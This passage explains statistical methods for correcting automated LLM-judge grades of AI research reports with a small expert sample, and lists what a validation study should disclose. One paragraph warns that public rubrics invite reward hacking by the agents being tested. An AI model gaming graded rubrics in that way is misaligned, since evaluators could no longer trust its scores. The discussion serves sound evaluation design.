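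Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining many automated grades with a few human ones. It measures the grader's average error on the reports that experts also graded, then subtracts that error from the grader's result on the rest. For the investment firm, the calculation is

80% − (79% − 66%) = 67%

The standard error has two parts. One comes from the 1,000 automated grades, and the other from the grader's errors on the 100 reports with both kinds of grade. There the difference between grader and experts was +1 for the 17 false passes, −1 for the four false fails and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.21 − 0.13² = 0.193, so the standard error is

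√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.193 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points

The experts' 100 grades alone give 66%, with a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 100) = 4.7 points. The correction therefore removes the grader's bias but saves almost no expert work. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part, so running the grader on 10,000 reports instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only to 4.4 points.

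The method can be tuned to give the automated grades less weight when they are poor. *PPI++* (2023) chooses a weight between relying on the human grades alone and applying the full correction. Here the best weight is about 0.54. An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works backwards from two rates: the grader passes 94% of the reports experts accept and fails 50% of those they reject. Its estimate is

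(0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.50 − 1) = 68%

| Method | Estimated share of sound reports | Standard error | Expert grades needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grades only | 80% | 1.3 points | doesn't apply, because the estimate is biased |
| 100 expert grades only | 66% | 4.7 points | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 68% | about 8 points | about 33 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 67% | 4.6 points | about 107 |
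| The same, with tuning | 67% | 4.1 points | about 131 |

The uncorrected figure looks by far the most precise, but it is the most likely to mislead a client. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the grader because it divides by a small number (0.44), which magnifies any error in the two rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

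Tuning has a limit too. Dorner and colleagues show that how far it can reduce the number of expert grades needed depends on the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts', which is 0.51 here. Even with unlimited automated grades, the 100 expert grades would be only as informative as at most 100 / (1 − 0.51²), or about 135, expert grades alone. Dorner and colleagues also prove that if a grader is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. Their experiments used older models, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. This second limit may well apply to the newest agents, since they could be better at the task than the grader.

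The correction becomes worthwhile when the grader makes few mistakes. If it made three false passes and two false fails instead of 17 and four, the standard error would fall to 2.7 points, and the 100 expert grades combined with the grader would give as precise an estimate as about 310 expert grades alone. Developers who want to save expert time should therefore improve the grader before they run it on more reports.

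The calculation is valid only if the 100 reports are a random sample of the kind the firm wants to know about. If experts graded only reports that a client had complained about, the correction would be too large. The firm also can't use the same 100 reports both to adjust the grader's prompt and to measure its error, since *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method requires predictions made independently of the data used for the estimate. With very few human grades, the corrected estimate can be less accurate than one based on the human grades alone. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore requires at least 15, but that is too few to aim for, because an estimate from 15 expert grades alone would have a standard error of about 12 points.

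The correction also treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so it carries over any errors they made. It applies only to the overall rate, so the firm would know that about a fifth of the 800 reports the grader passed are probably bad, but not which ones.

### What a validation report should disclose

When Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies, they recorded each grader's model and version, the measures of agreement, the number of cases and whether anyone had compared the grader with experts. These are a reasonable minimum. Someone deciding whether to rely on a grader also needs:

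- the decisions the grades are meant to support, such as ranking agents or choosing reports for review
- the full prompt, rubric, weights and pass mark, along with the date of the test
- how the developers chose the reports, which agents wrote them, and which reports or tasks they later removed
- who the experts were, what they were told, how long they spent on each report and how often they agreed
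- the counts of each combination of verdicts, including ties, separately for each agent
- a description of the worst errors in reports that passed
- whether anyone used the rubric or the grader to train the agents being tested
- who is responsible for the grades, and what change would require a new test

The counts are probably the most valuable item and take up the least space. A reader can use the four counts in the investment firm's table to calculate the agreement rate, kappa, the bias, and the share of passed reports that are bad. A reader given only the 79% agreement rate could not calculate the other three. Developers should also keep the individual verdicts so that others can recalculate the results under a different rule for ties.

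If every rubric is public, AI developers can train on them, which makes reward hacking more likely. The benchmark's developers could instead publish the rubrics for some tasks and keep the rest private, with an outside reviewer checking that the private ones are similar. Results would be harder to reproduce, but this is better than a fully public test that no longer measures anything useful.

Disclosure also can't keep a validation study from going out of date. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark in which experts judge AI's answers to executives' decision problems, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. New models become harder to add as the original experts become unavailable. A firm that depends on automated grades should budget for a new expert sample whenever the agent, the grader or the type of question changes. Reviewing 100 reports at an hour and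 a half each would take 150 hours, which is a lot for a small firm but a tenth of the time needed to review all 1,000.

### Linking grades to later outcomes

The fourth premise, that scores predict what matters in use, has the least evidence. No published study seems to have compared research reports' automated grades with what happened afterwards. Expert approval can't substitute for such a study, because experts can also be impressed by an argument that turns out to be wrong. The third assumption behind ICD 203, that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments, also lacks this kind of evidence for human analysts.

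A firm could collect the evidence itself by saving each report's grade and then recording whether the report's forecasts came true, whether anyone later had to correct it, and whether the client changed a decision because of it. ICD 203's probability terms would help with checking the forecasts. If an agent calls 100 events "likely" and only 30 of them happen, the agent is overconfident, even if its reports received high grades.

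Such a study would have to be fairly large, because luck affects outcomes. A flood can upset the forecast in a sound report on a mining company, and a careless report can be right by accident. Suppose the main forecast comes true in 65% of reports that pass and 55% of those that fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the firm would need about 370 reports in each group. If 20% of reports fail, it would have to grade around 1,900 to get enough failures.

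The firm would also have to track the forecasts in the reports it rejected. Otherwise, it could learn how often the forecasts in passed reports were right, but not whether those in rejected reports were any less accurate.
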